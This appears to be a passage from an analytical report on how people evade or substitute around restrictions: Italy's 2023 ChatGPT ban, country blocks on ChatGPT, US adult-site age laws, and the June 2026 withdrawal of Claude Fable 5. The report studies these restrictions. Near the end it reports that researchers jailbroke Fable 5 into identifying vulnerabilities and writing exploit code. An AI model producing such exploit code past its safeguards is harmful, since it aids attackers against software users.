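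Over the next three working days, the difference in releases was small and not significant. The researchers think developers had lost time looking for ways around the ban, which fits the timing of the VPN searches. The study found no sign that Italy later had more releases than usual, as would be expected if developers had just postponed them by a few days.

### More output from newer users

The 2024 study measures whether a user produced anything on a given day, for example by contributing code or resolving a reported problem. Releases count too, but they are so rare that even halving their number would hardly affect this measure. The study's result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier one.

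On an average day, 23% of users produced something. During the ban, this share rose in Italy by 0.6 percentage points relative to the comparison countries, with a standard error of 0.8, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether overall output rose or fell. Among users who had joined GitHub before 2017, the share fell by 0.8 points, which is also well within the margin of error. There is weak evidence that these experienced users resolved fewer reported problems. Among users who had joined in 2017 or later, the share rose by 1.9 points.

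Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was hindering less experienced developers, because it often gives wrong answers about code and beginners struggle to spot the errors. They cite research in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. But the rise of 1.9 points is only significant at the 10% level, and after a correction for the number of outcomes tested, chance alone would produce such a result about 18% of the time.

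The result for quality is stronger. The researchers measure quality by the share of a user's proposed changes that a project accepts. Among newer users, this share rose by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.6%, and the increase remains significant after the correction. The average is low because days without proposals count as zero, so the measure also rises when people get work accepted on more days, even if the quality of each proposal stays the same.

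The researchers checked their method with placebo tests, which repeat the analysis for a time when there was no ban and so should show no effect. When they set the ban's start a week early, the acceptance measure for newer Italian users fell by 0.6 points. That week is the baseline for the main analysis, so part of the later rise may be a return to normal after an unusually poor week.

The Easter holidays are another possible explanation. Easter Sunday fell on 9 April, and the study's last day was the Thursday before it, which is a public holiday in most of Spain. If people in the comparison countries started their holidays earlier than Italians did, Italian output would seem to rise. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore ran a second placebo test on the week before Easter 2022. The share of newer Italian users who produced something rose by 1.6 points that week, almost as much as during the ban.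 This estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points, so it could be due to chance, but a test this imprecise can't rule out Easter as the cause. The main results do hold up when the researchers leave out Spain, Austria or France in turn, which gives some support to the ban as the explanation.

The overall result also depends on whether the analysis allows Italian output to follow its own straight-line trend across the eight days, as the main analysis does. Without the trend, output rises by 1.2 points across all users and the result is clearly significant. Eight days of data are too few to separate a trend from a sudden change with much confidence.

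### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Bonabi and colleagues studied a longer period, with eight weeks of data before the ban and four after it. They also adjusted for the number of working days in each country and selected French and Portuguese developers whose earlier activity was similar to the Italians'. After the ban, productivity returned to within 1% of its earlier level, which makes it more likely that the ban caused the 6.4% fall.

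Their other headline figure, a 9.6% increase in knowledge sharing (reviewing other people's code, reporting problems and joining discussions), isn't an estimate of the effect of access to ChatGPT. It compares the four weeks after the ban with the eight weeks before it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. During the ban itself, knowledge sharing fell by 2.8%, which isn't statistically significant. The researchers suggest that getting ChatGPT back freed time for helping others, but that doesn't explain why developers helped more than they had before losing it.

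Output fell by 15.2% among the quarter of developers who had joined GitHub most recently, while more experienced developers showed no significant change. The newest developers' output was still 8.5% below its earlier level in the month after the ban. The researchers suggest that these developers may have needed time to recover. But new developers in Italy may have been falling behind those elsewhere for another reason, in which case the 15.2% overstates the effect of the ban.

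### Why the results disagree

Kreitmeir and Raschky find that newer developers produced more without ChatGPT, while Bonabi and colleagues find that they produced much less. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the studies, since a few days may be too short to show how a tool affects software projects. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they measured the 8.7% fall in the first week, 1 to 7 April, which includes all four days of the ban that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined.

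A better explanation may be that the studies count output differently. A measure of whether someone produced anything gives every developer equal weight, while a count of contributions depends heavily on the most active developers. Suppose nine developers each make one contribution a week and a tenth makes 91. If the nine make two each during a ban and the tenth makes 80, total output falls from 100 to 98, even though nine of the ten developers produced more. This can't explain everything either, because newer users in the 2024 study also produced more when the researchers analysed the number of contributions. However, that analysis used logarithms, which reduce the influence of very active users.

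The studies also define newer users differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky include anyone who joined in 2017 or later, about half their sample, some of whom had been on the site for six years. Account age is also a poor guide to skill, since an experienced programmer can open a new account. The studies differ in their baselines, comparison countries and treatment of holidays as well. Running both methods on the same developers and days, and changing one choice at a time, would show which of these differences matters most.

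Comparisons between countries may also be wrong because developers work together across borders. Suppose an Italian resolves two fewer problems during the ban and a French colleague resolves those two instead. Difference-in-differences would find a loss of four, although the project lost nothing. If the French colleague had to wait for the Italian, both would produce less and the method would understate the loss. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italians with other Europeans working on the same projects and found that experienced Italians' output fell, which they had not found in their main analysis. The closer comparison may have revealed a real loss, or colleagues elsewhere may have taken over some of the work.

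The studies disagree about which alternatives to ChatGPT Italians could use. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky, they could still use the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. Bonabi and colleagues checked the launch dates and found that neither was available in Europe until after their study period. Bertomeu and colleagues give the same launch date for Bard, 13 July 2023. The main legal substitute for programmers was GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code. Output fell by 5.2% on projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% on projects in other languages. Some switching to Copilot would produce this pattern, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Developers have many more alternatives today than Italy's had then, so the loss from a similar ban on a single chatbot could be much smaller.

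### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues looked for effects on the wider economy. They rated companies' exposure to ChatGPT by how much of their employees' work it could do or speed up, then compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the share prices of the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than those of the less exposed ones. Small and new companies did particularly badly.

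The 9% is the gap between more and less exposed companies, not a fall in the value of Italian companies overall. If the more exposed half of the market lost 4.5% and the other half gained 4.5%, the gap would be 9% and the total would stay the same. The researchers found no significant change in the Italian market's total value, though they caution that such a change is difficult to measure. They suggest that the ban may have protected large listed companies from smaller unlisted rivals.

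A month without ChatGPT is also too short to explain a 9% gap. A company worth 15 times its annual profit is worth 180 months of profit, so losing one month's profit would reduce its value by about 0.6%. Investors must have been reacting to something longer-lasting, such as the prospect of stricter AI rules in Italy, or to news unrelated to the ban. The share prices of exposed companies had not recovered two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits either explanation. The 9% gap is therefore a poor measure of what people lost by going without ChatGPT for four weeks.

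*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a later, peer-reviewed version of this research. It focuses on financial analysts, and its abstract doesn't mention the 9% result. It compares analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who cover the same company. This is a closer comparison than one between countries because both groups respond to the same company's news. The analysts in Italy published fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate.

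The researchers also checked the analysts' reports with software that detects AI-written text and found fewer signs of AI use during the ban. Detection software makes mistakes, but if its error rate stayed the same, the drop still suggests that many analysts obeyed the ban. The GitHub studies have no such evidence that the people they followed had used ChatGPT and then stopped. Analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-written text were also more strongly affected, as one would expect if losing ChatGPT was the cause.

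### What evasion does to the estimate

Evasion pulls the estimate towards zero, so Bonabi and colleagues argue that the 6.4% can only understate the effect of losing access to ChatGPT. But the figure needs no correction as an estimate of the ban's effect on these developers, because evasion was part of what happened when Italy imposed the ban.

Estimating the access effect also requires allowing for developers who had never used ChatGPT. Suppose 40% of developers used it before the ban and a quarter of those evaded the ban. Only 30% of developers then lost access, so an average fall of 6.4% across all developers implies an average fall of about 21% among those who lost it. If 80% had used it and the same fraction evaded the ban, the fall would be about 11%. The researchers know neither the share who used ChatGPT nor the share who evaded the ban, so the data are compatible with a wide range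 of access effects.

The argument also assumes that evaders lose no output, but Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute the fall in releases to time spent evading the ban. If evaders do lose output, correcting for evasion can make the estimate too large. Suppose half of all users evade a ban and lose 4% of their output through the extra trouble, while the other half obey and lose 8%. The average loss is 6%. Dividing this by the share who obeyed gives an access effect of 12% instead of the true 8%.

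Bonabi and colleagues assumed that few people had set up a VPN by the first week, but searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day. Their weekly estimates don't show evasion gradually spreading either. Compared with the week before the ban, output was 7.9% lower in the first week, 2.9% lower in the second, 0.7% lower in the third and 7.4% lower in the fourth. If developers had steadily found ways back to ChatGPT, the loss should have stayed small in the fourth week. These estimates are imprecise, and some of the variation is probably chance.

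### The missing side of the comparison

None of these studies measured the privacy harm that the ban was meant to address. In WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), Bertomeu criticised the Italian authority for acting without consulting the people affected and called for careful cost-benefit analysis before such decisions. His research covers only the costs, so it can't show whether the ban was worthwhile. That also depends on what people gained from the age checks and the right to object to the use of their data.

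Measuring those gains would require different data, such as how many children the age checks kept out, how many people objected to OpenAI using their data and whether it then stopped. It would also require a different comparison. According to a press release about the reopening, users across Europe and people who don't use ChatGPT would get more rights. If people in France gained the same rights as people in Italy, a difference-in-differences comparison with France would show no privacy benefit, even if the benefit was large. The study period would also need to be longer, because the GitHub studies cover at most four weeks after ChatGPT returned and new privacy rights could benefit people for years.

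## Measuring workarounds in blocked countries and on restricted websites

People who get around a restriction usually have a reason to hide it. A scientist in China who uses ChatGPT breaks OpenAI's rules and may not admit it in a survey. OpenAI's user counts by country also miss her if she connects through a VPN. Even people who are free to use AI under-report it. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) cites surveys from 2023 suggesting that perhaps 25–30% of researchers had used AI to help write manuscripts, yet fewer than 500 papers in two large databases acknowledged such use that year. Researchers therefore look for traces of evasion in what people write or in the websites their devices visit.

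### Signs of ChatGPT in scientific papers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not offer it in China, Russia or Iran. Opening an account required a phone number and an internet address in a permitted country. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, estimated how much scientists in blocked countries used it anyway. They collected about 340,000 preprints (papers that researchers post online before peer review) from bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine, and from arXiv, which covers mostly computing, physics and mathematics.

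The researchers took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. Early ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate" and avoided others. On new abstracts, the classifier was right 97% of the time in biology and medicine and 94% on arXiv.

By August 2023, the classifier found signs of ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints. The share was 22.3% for China and 11.1% for countries with legal access.

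The paper's abstract describes use as "7.7% higher" in restricted countries without saying whether this is relative or in percentage points. It must mean percentage points, because a relative increase of 7.7% would raise 11.1% to only 11.9%, far below the figure for China, which produced over 80% of the preprints from blocked countries. After adjusting for subject and month, Bao and colleagues found a gap of 7.9 points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points on arXiv. When they classified the biology and medicine preprints by the last author's country, the gap was 7.7 points, which may be the source of the headline figure. If so, that figure doesn't apply to arXiv. The abstract of the later journal version, which Price (2025) reprints in *Journal Article*, still leaves out the unit.

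### False positives and missed cases

The classifier might flag more Chinese preprints simply because their authors write English differently. Bao and colleagues checked this by applying it to preprints from before ChatGPT's release, when almost every flag must have been a mistake:

| Preprints from before ChatGPT | Blocked countries | Countries with access |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 2.35% | 2.01% |
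| arXiv | 2.77% | 4.45% |

In biology and medicine, the difference of about a third of a point is far too small to explain the 7.9-point gap. On arXiv, the classifier made more mistakes on preprints from countries with access, so the real gap may be larger than 2.2 points.

The classifier is run only on abstracts, so this check misses other uses of ChatGPT, such as writing code or summarising papers. Suppose 20% of scientists in each of two countries use ChatGPT, but 90% of the users in one country and only 50% in the other polish their abstracts with it. Even a perfect classifier would detect its use in 18% of abstracts from the first country and 10% from the second. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that such a difference could hide a real effect of the block.

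They also examined the period up to 5 February 2023 separately, because ChatGPT was then the only major chatbot open to the public. They found no gap in biology and medicine. On arXiv, use was 2.1 points lower in blocked countries, which is not statistically significant. The gap was significant when they went by the first author's country (2.5 points) or the last author's (2.9 points). This is weak evidence that the block worked at first, because the classifier had already flagged 1.7 points fewer arXiv preprints from blocked countries before ChatGPT existed, so most of the difference is probably due to false positives. Scientists also can't have used ChatGPT much for most of the papers they posted in those ten weeks.

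### Why the effect of the block remains unknown

Chinese scientists may have more to gain from ChatGPT than British or American ones, because it helps them write in English. Suppose 30% of preprints from China would have shown signs of ChatGPT use without the block, and the block reduced this to 22%. The data would look the same if the block had no effect and demand was only 22%.

Bao and colleagues tried to rule out the first possibility by comparing Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was again higher in the blocked countries, by 2.2 percentage points. This makes it less likely that the block had a large effect, but scientists in these countries may differ in how much they want the tool, for instance because some face more pressure to publish in international journals. Gray cites another study in which words typical of AI were about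 four times as common in papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan as in those from Britain or Australia. ChatGPT was legal in South Korea and Taiwan, so the need for help with English may have affected use more than legal access did.

A difference-in-differences study would need a period when ChatGPT was available to Chinese scientists, but OpenAI excluded China from launch. Nobody had the tool before then, so subtracting pre-launch results removes false positives but gives no information about demand.

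Countries that gained access later would provide a better test. ChatGPT became available in Ukraine in February 2023, in Saudi Arabia that August, and in Egypt and Vietnam in November. If use then rose sharply in these countries compared with countries whose access hadn't changed, the block had probably been limiting it. But these countries post few preprints. China, Russia and Iran together account for almost all preprints from blocked countries. OpenAI also tightened its blocking of users in unsupported countries in July 2024, but by then scientists in China could legally use Chinese chatbots.

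The study therefore provides good evidence that the block did not keep use in China to a minimum. Its conclusion that geographic restrictions have "proven ineffective" in science goes further than the evidence. The study also can't provide a circumvention rate, because that would require knowing how many people would have used ChatGPT without the block.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking of countries for software in *Who is using AI to code?*. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions, which are self-contained blocks of code. They estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote 30.1% of the functions that US developers contributed to GitHub, 21.6% of those from India, 15.4% from Russia and 11.7% from China. They suggest that sanctions may limit AI use inside firms more than use by individuals. But many Chinese programmers use a rival site,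 Gitee, so those on GitHub may not be typical. Help with English is also less valuable for writing code than for writing papers, so neither ranking isolates the effect of a block.

### Whether detection works on newer models

A classifier like the one Bao and colleagues used in 2023 would probably miss most AI-assisted text today. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that "delve" was almost absent from papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. One reason is that newer models no longer favour the word, according to *Beyond Via* (2026). Authors also changed their habits. Gray notes that several well-known marker words became rarer from March and April 2024, just as studies publicised them, while lesser-known ones kept spreading.

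Counts of the word "delve" would suggest that scientists used AI less in 2025. A government block introduced at the start of that year would therefore seem to have worked. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) explains that some methods assume AI always makes marker words such as "delve" more common by the same factor. These methods can't be used to distinguish a change in how many people use AI from a change in how easy its text is to detect.

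Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, measured how quickly detectors of AI-written text go out of date. They had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts, and set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model, which is no better than flagging at random. A simpler detector based on word frequencies also failed when a new generation of models arrived.

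Retraining solves much of the problem. Detectors trained on a particular model version typically caught 99.9% of that version's rewrites. But in a real study, nobody knows which models the authors used. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained one detector on all 23 versions, it still missed a third of the rewrites by Meta's Muse Glimmer. Running 23 separate detectors and counting a flag from any of them caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged 12% of human-written abstracts. Researchers can correct for a known error rate when they estimate a national total, but that correction doesn't help a journal editor judge a single paper.

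Comparisons between countries are harder to correct, because a block changes which models people use. Suppose 30% of scientists in each of two countries use AI for their abstracts. In the country with access, they use a model whose text the detector catches 95% of the time. In the blocked country, they have switched to a local model whose text the detector catches 40% of the time. Leaving aside false positives, the detector would flag 28.5% of abstracts in the first country and 12% in the second. The block would seem to have cut AI use by more than half, when it had only led scientists to switch models.

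### What happened to 100 hours on adult websites

A study of adult websites measured circumvention, substitution and giving up together more directly than any study of an AI restriction has. Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws requiring these sites to verify that visitors are at least 18. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking everyone in almost all of these states, including adults. Its two main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

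*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) uses browsing records from about 550,000 computers and mobile devices whose owners had let the research company Comscore track them. Comscore's software runs on the device, so it records visits even when the owner uses a VPN. The company also links each device to a home area that doesn't change when a VPN disguises the device's location.

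For each of 15 states, the researchers compared the change in time spent on adult sites with the change in states that had no block or did not have one yet. They then combined the 15 comparisons. The main results describe the fifth to ninth weeks of the block, counting the week in which it began as the first. For the 25 most popular sites, Brown and colleagues summarise the results per 100 hours of earlier use:

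| What happened to the time | Hours | Share of restricted hours |
|---|---|---|
| Was already on sites that never restricted access | 50 | not applicable |
| Continued on restricted sites, mainly through VPNs | 30 | 60% |
| Moved to unrestricted sites | 10 | 20% |
| Stopped | 10 | 20% |

Ten of the 100 hours stopped, so total use fell by 10%. But the restrictions applied to only 50 of those hours, and 10 out of 50 is 20%. The two figures are related as follows:

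fall in all use = share of use on restricted sites × share of restricted use that stops = 50% × 20% = 10%

The restricted sites' own records would give a third figure, a 40% fall. Their traffic fell from 50 hours to 30, which counts the 10 hours that moved elsewhere as lost. That fall is four times as large as the 10% fall in total use, which is the policy's effect on the total time adults spend on these sites.

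These are shares of time rather than of people, so the 60 percent of restricted hours that continued could come from a few heavy users who installed VPNs while most visitors left. The 10 hours that moved are also a net change, so some of them could come from people who already used both kinds of site and shifted some of their time.

### How firm the shares are

Brown and colleagues could not see whether a device was using a VPN. They attribute the time that remained on restricted sites to VPNs because they know of no other explanation that could account for that much time. Some of it must have other causes. Visitors might have briefly viewed the page announcing the block, or Comscore might have placed some devices in the wrong state. Time on Pornhub fell by 54% in the full sample and by 60% among devices whose state was more certain. The difference may be due to chance, but it is what one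 would expect if location errors had made evasion look more common than it was.

A smaller problem is that the calculation counts adults' legal visits to Pornhub from Louisiana as evasion. Pornhub stayed open there and used an outside company to check ages. A few other sites in the top 25 also let visitors verify their age.

Total time on all adult sites, including small ones, fell by about 3% in the first four weeks and 8% in the next five. The drop was smaller at first partly because most blocks began late in the week, so the first week was largely normal. Even so, a study that stopped after a month would have found less than half of the later effect, and these data don't cover what happened after nine weeks.

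The panel also differs from the general population. Computers make up 87% of its devices, whereas Pornhub reports that about 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. Comscore can't see private browsing, which many visitors probably use. Brown and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the comparison between states, because private browsing doesn't bypass a block and they saw no increase in the use of another privacy tool. The shares could still differ among people who always browse privately. But the broad finding holds across the groups Brown and colleagues examined, none of which reduced its total time by more than 15%.

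### Why search data can't give these shares

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied the same laws using Google searches. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a method because it gave a striking result, and repeated the analysis with many reasonable variations. For each state with a law, they built a synthetic control from states without one. After three months, searches for the largest compliant site were down 51%, searches for the largest noncompliant site were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%.

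The directions agree with the browsing records, and the 51% fall in searches for the restricted site is close to the 54% fall in time on Pornhub. But the three percentages have different starting points, so subtracting one from another doesn't give a meaningful result. If people in a state at first made 100 searches a day for the restricted site and 100 for its rival, the restricted site lost 51 searches and the rival gained about 48. If they at first made only 40 for the rival, it gained about 19. Google Trends, the public tool that Lang and colleagues used, reports search interest on a relative scale, not the number of searches.

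Even the actual number of searches would not give the number of hours. Lang and colleagues found that searches for the sites track visits to them, so searches are a reasonable guide to whether visits are rising or falling. But regular visitors may go straight to a site without searching, and searches for VPNs are as weak a measure of evasion here as they were in Italy.

VPNs distort the search data because Google infers where a search comes from using the internet address, which a VPN changes. If someone in Texas connects through a server in California and searches for Pornhub, Google Trends counts the search in California. Recorded searches in Texas fall even though the person still visits the site. If California is part of the synthetic control, the added searches there exaggerate the apparent fall further. Lang and colleagues conclude that the laws probably reduced total consumption, but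 the search data alone can't show by how much or what share of people evaded the block.

### From adult websites to AI

The same calculation can be applied to an AI restriction, but not with the adult-site shares. The earlier example assumed that, of 100 attempted attacks a week, 20 stop, 50 move to another tool and 30 evade the safeguard. With the adult-site shares, 20 would stop, 20 would move and 60 would evade, and 7.6 attacks a week would succeed instead of 7. There is no particular reason to think that attackers divide the same way as visitors to adult websites, and several differences could matter a great deal.

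The effect of a restriction depends partly on what substitutes are available. Half of all time on adult websites was already spent on sites that ignored the laws and offered free videos much like Pornhub's. Restricting an ordinary chatbot likewise leaves dozens of alternatives, but if the restricted model is the only one that can do a certain task, more people may give up or evade the restriction. Lost quality also matters more with AI. For adult websites, the researchers counted an hour on any site as equal. If 10 hours of programming move to a model that is only 70% as productive, the programmers lose the equivalent of 3 hours, even though total time stays the same.

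Evasion also takes more effort when a service checks accounts and payments. Pornhub blocked visitors by internet address alone, so a VPN was enough to get around the block. Someone who wants a blocked AI service may also need a foreign phone number or a payment card, and may lose the account if the company identifies it as fraudulent. These checks probably discourage casual users most. But people began selling ways around the ChatGPT block. Bao and colleagues report that people in restricted countries could buy approved accounts, phone numbers and access through intermediaries.

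Professional users could evade restrictions more or less often than private users. A scientist who needs to publish in English has more reason to buy an account than someone who is just curious, and Bao and colleagues caution that scientists may be unusually good at finding workarounds. A bank's employees may want the tool just as much, but the bank faces legal and security risks if it buys access from an unofficial reseller. The same restriction could therefore have little effect on independent researchers and a large one on big companies, which an average across both groups would hide.

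Averages can also hide the effect on the people a restriction is meant to protect. The age-verification laws are meant to protect minors, but Comscore's panel contains only adults. Adding minors would help only if researchers could identify them. Suppose minors account for 5 of 100 hours of use, and the total falls to 90. Minors may have stopped completely while adults cut their use by 5 hours, or adults may have cut theirs by 10 while minors changed nothing.

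Brown and colleagues found conflicting indirect evidence about how the laws affect minors. People aged 18 to 24 reduced their use less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they turned to VPNs more. If teenagers resemble young adults, the laws may affect them less than they affect most adults. But use fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without, which might mean that children who shared the family computer stopped. It is similarly hard to measure how an age limit on an AI service affects minors, or how a restriction aimed at the tiny fraction of users who plan attacks affects those users.

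A panel like Comscore's could follow people from a restricted chatbot to its rivals if it also recorded mobile apps. It would be less useful for tracking programmers, who often reach a model through other software without opening its website. It would also miss people who run an open-weight model on their own machines. They might visit a website once to download a model that they then use for months, so their browsing records would look much like those of people who had stopped using AI.

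## Usage records from the 18-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, users of Claude Fable 5 could not keep their access through a VPN, as people can with a blocked website, because Anthropic had switched the model off everywhere. There was almost no way around the withdrawal, so people had to use another model or do without. Records from a model marketplace and from GitHub give some idea of what ordinary users did, but not of what attackers did.

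### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On Friday 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export of either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever they were (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.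 The programmer Willison (2026), whose script kept sending requests to Fable 5, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that a second letter on 26 June let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a little over 18 days, which some accounts round up to 19.

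Fable 5 returned with an extra safety classifier. Until 7 July, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly usage limit on it, and after that they had to pay with credits. A comparison of usage before and after the withdrawal will therefore also include the effects of these changes.

### The government's grounds and Anthropic's account

Lutnick's letter said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to. S&P Global's (2026) account of this testimony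 includes no findings from the evaluation.

The order's legal basis is also in dispute. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada argues that the order exceeds the government's powers. An essay in the Harvard Law Review treats it as unsettled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad receives a model's reply.

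Anthropic understood the order as a response to a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only "minor" vulnerabilities that were already known. The company first mentioned the exploit code in its account of 30 June.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It also trained the new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifier blocks.

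Several of these claims rest on Anthropic alone:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The government cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Reuters, which saw the letter |
| Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time | Anthropic alone |
| Weaker models reproduced the results | Anthropic alone |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic alone |
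| CAISI considers the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view |

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* says that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls ended, though this doesn't confirm what CAISI concluded.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the outputs in the Amazon report carried almost no marginal risk. But a technique that has only been tried on easy tasks might also work on hard ones. To check, testers would have to use it on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but gives no results from such a test. Anthropic's test results also don't settle the concern in Lutnick's letter, which was about who might obtain the models rather than about one jailbreak.

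The 99% figure covers a single technique, and Anthropic gives neither the number of attempts nor the new rate of false alarms. The only public figures on how much performance users lost come from BridgeMind, which runs coding benchmarks. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reported that BridgeMind repeated its tests after the return and found that Fable 5's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9. BridgeMind blamed the new safeguards for passing too many tasks to Opus 4.8. Nobody has verified these results. One check would be to run Opus 4.8 alone on the same tests, because passing tasks to it shouldn't push Fable 5's score far below Opus 4.8's.

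### Attacks prevented

Nobody has estimated how many attacks the withdrawal prevented. The number may be small, because the public had Fable 5 for less than four days and attackers could still use Opus 4.8 and other models afterwards. The number would be larger if someone had found, or was about to find, a jailbreak that gave access to the abilities of Mythos 5.

The withdrawal may also have allowed some attacks. The partners who used Mythos 5 to defend their systems lost access to it for at least two weeks, and may have left vulnerabilities open that they would otherwise have fixed. It is therefore unknown whether the withdrawal increased or decreased attacks overall.

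Anthropic has better data on this than anyone outside the company. It requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, so it could have counted the accounts that tried to get dangerous help between 9 and 12 June and checked whether they then turned to Opus 4.8. It would still have trouble telling whether the owners of accounts that disappeared had given up or moved to another company's model.

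From 26 June, some US organisations had access to Mythos 5 again while other partners were still waiting, so a researcher could also compare how many vulnerabilities each group fixed. But the government chose organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, which probably fix vulnerabilities at a different rate anyway, and the difference in access may have lasted only a few days.

### OpenRouter's token shares

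OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models from different companies through one interface. It publishes the number of tokens each model processes. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used these counts to argue that Anthropic lost ground during the withdrawal, mainly to GLM, the open-weight models of the Chinese company Z.ai:

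| Week | Main events | Anthropic's share | GLM's share | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | None | 19.1% | 0% | 24 trillion |
| 9–15 June | Fable 5 released and withdrawn | 20.7% | 0% | 29 trillion |
| 16–22 June | GLM-5.2 launched | 17.7% | 4.7% | 32 trillion |
| 23–29 June | None | 17.6% | 6.7% | 32 trillion |

The size of Anthropic's loss depends on the starting point. One can also multiply its share by the total to get its number of tokens, which gives a different picture again:

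| Baseline | Change in share by 23–29 June | Change in tokens by 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|
| Week before release | −1.5 points | about +23% |
| Release week | −3.1 points | about −5% |

Neither baseline shows what Anthropic's share would have been in June if people had kept Fable 5. The week before release measures the share without the model, and the release week combines the excitement of a launch with three days after the withdrawal. With Fable 5 still available, the share might have kept rising above 20.7%, or slipped back as the novelty wore off.

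Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, so the shift cannot be attributed to the order. If Z.ai would have launched the model anyway, and the model took its 6.7% from every company in proportion to that company's share, Anthropic's 19.1% would have fallen to 19.1% × (1 − 0.067) = 17.8% without the order, almost exactly the share observed. Starting from 20.7%, the same calculation gives 19.3%, which leaves 1.7 points of the 3.1-point fall unexplained.

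From 13 to 15 June, Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 had not yet launched, so only these three days can show the effect of the withdrawal without the effect of the launch. Developers who wanted a GLM model could already use GLM-5.2's predecessor, GLM-5.1, but its traffic fell from about 63 billion tokens a day to between 36 and 50 billion. It then rose to about 230 billion on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, which suggests that the launch drew people to GLM. The three days are weak evidence, because two of them were a weekend and developers may need longer to change models.

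GLM's starting figure of 0% is also wrong. GLM-5.1 alone accounted for 63 billion tokens a day, nearly 2% of the total. The weekly shares match the daily figures only if they leave out GLM-5.1. With both models included, GLM's share rose from 1–2% to about 7%.

The five Chinese companies in the analysis did not gain share on OpenRouter as a group in June, although the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) described the withdrawal as an opening for Chinese companies. Together they had about 67% of tokens in the first week of the month and 66% in the last. GLM's gain was close to DeepSeek's loss of 6.8 points. The broader move to Chinese models began much earlier. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts Chinese open models at about 2% of usage in mid-2025 and over half by June 2026.

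Company shares also can't show people moving from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic makes both. They leave out everyone who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's website and apps.

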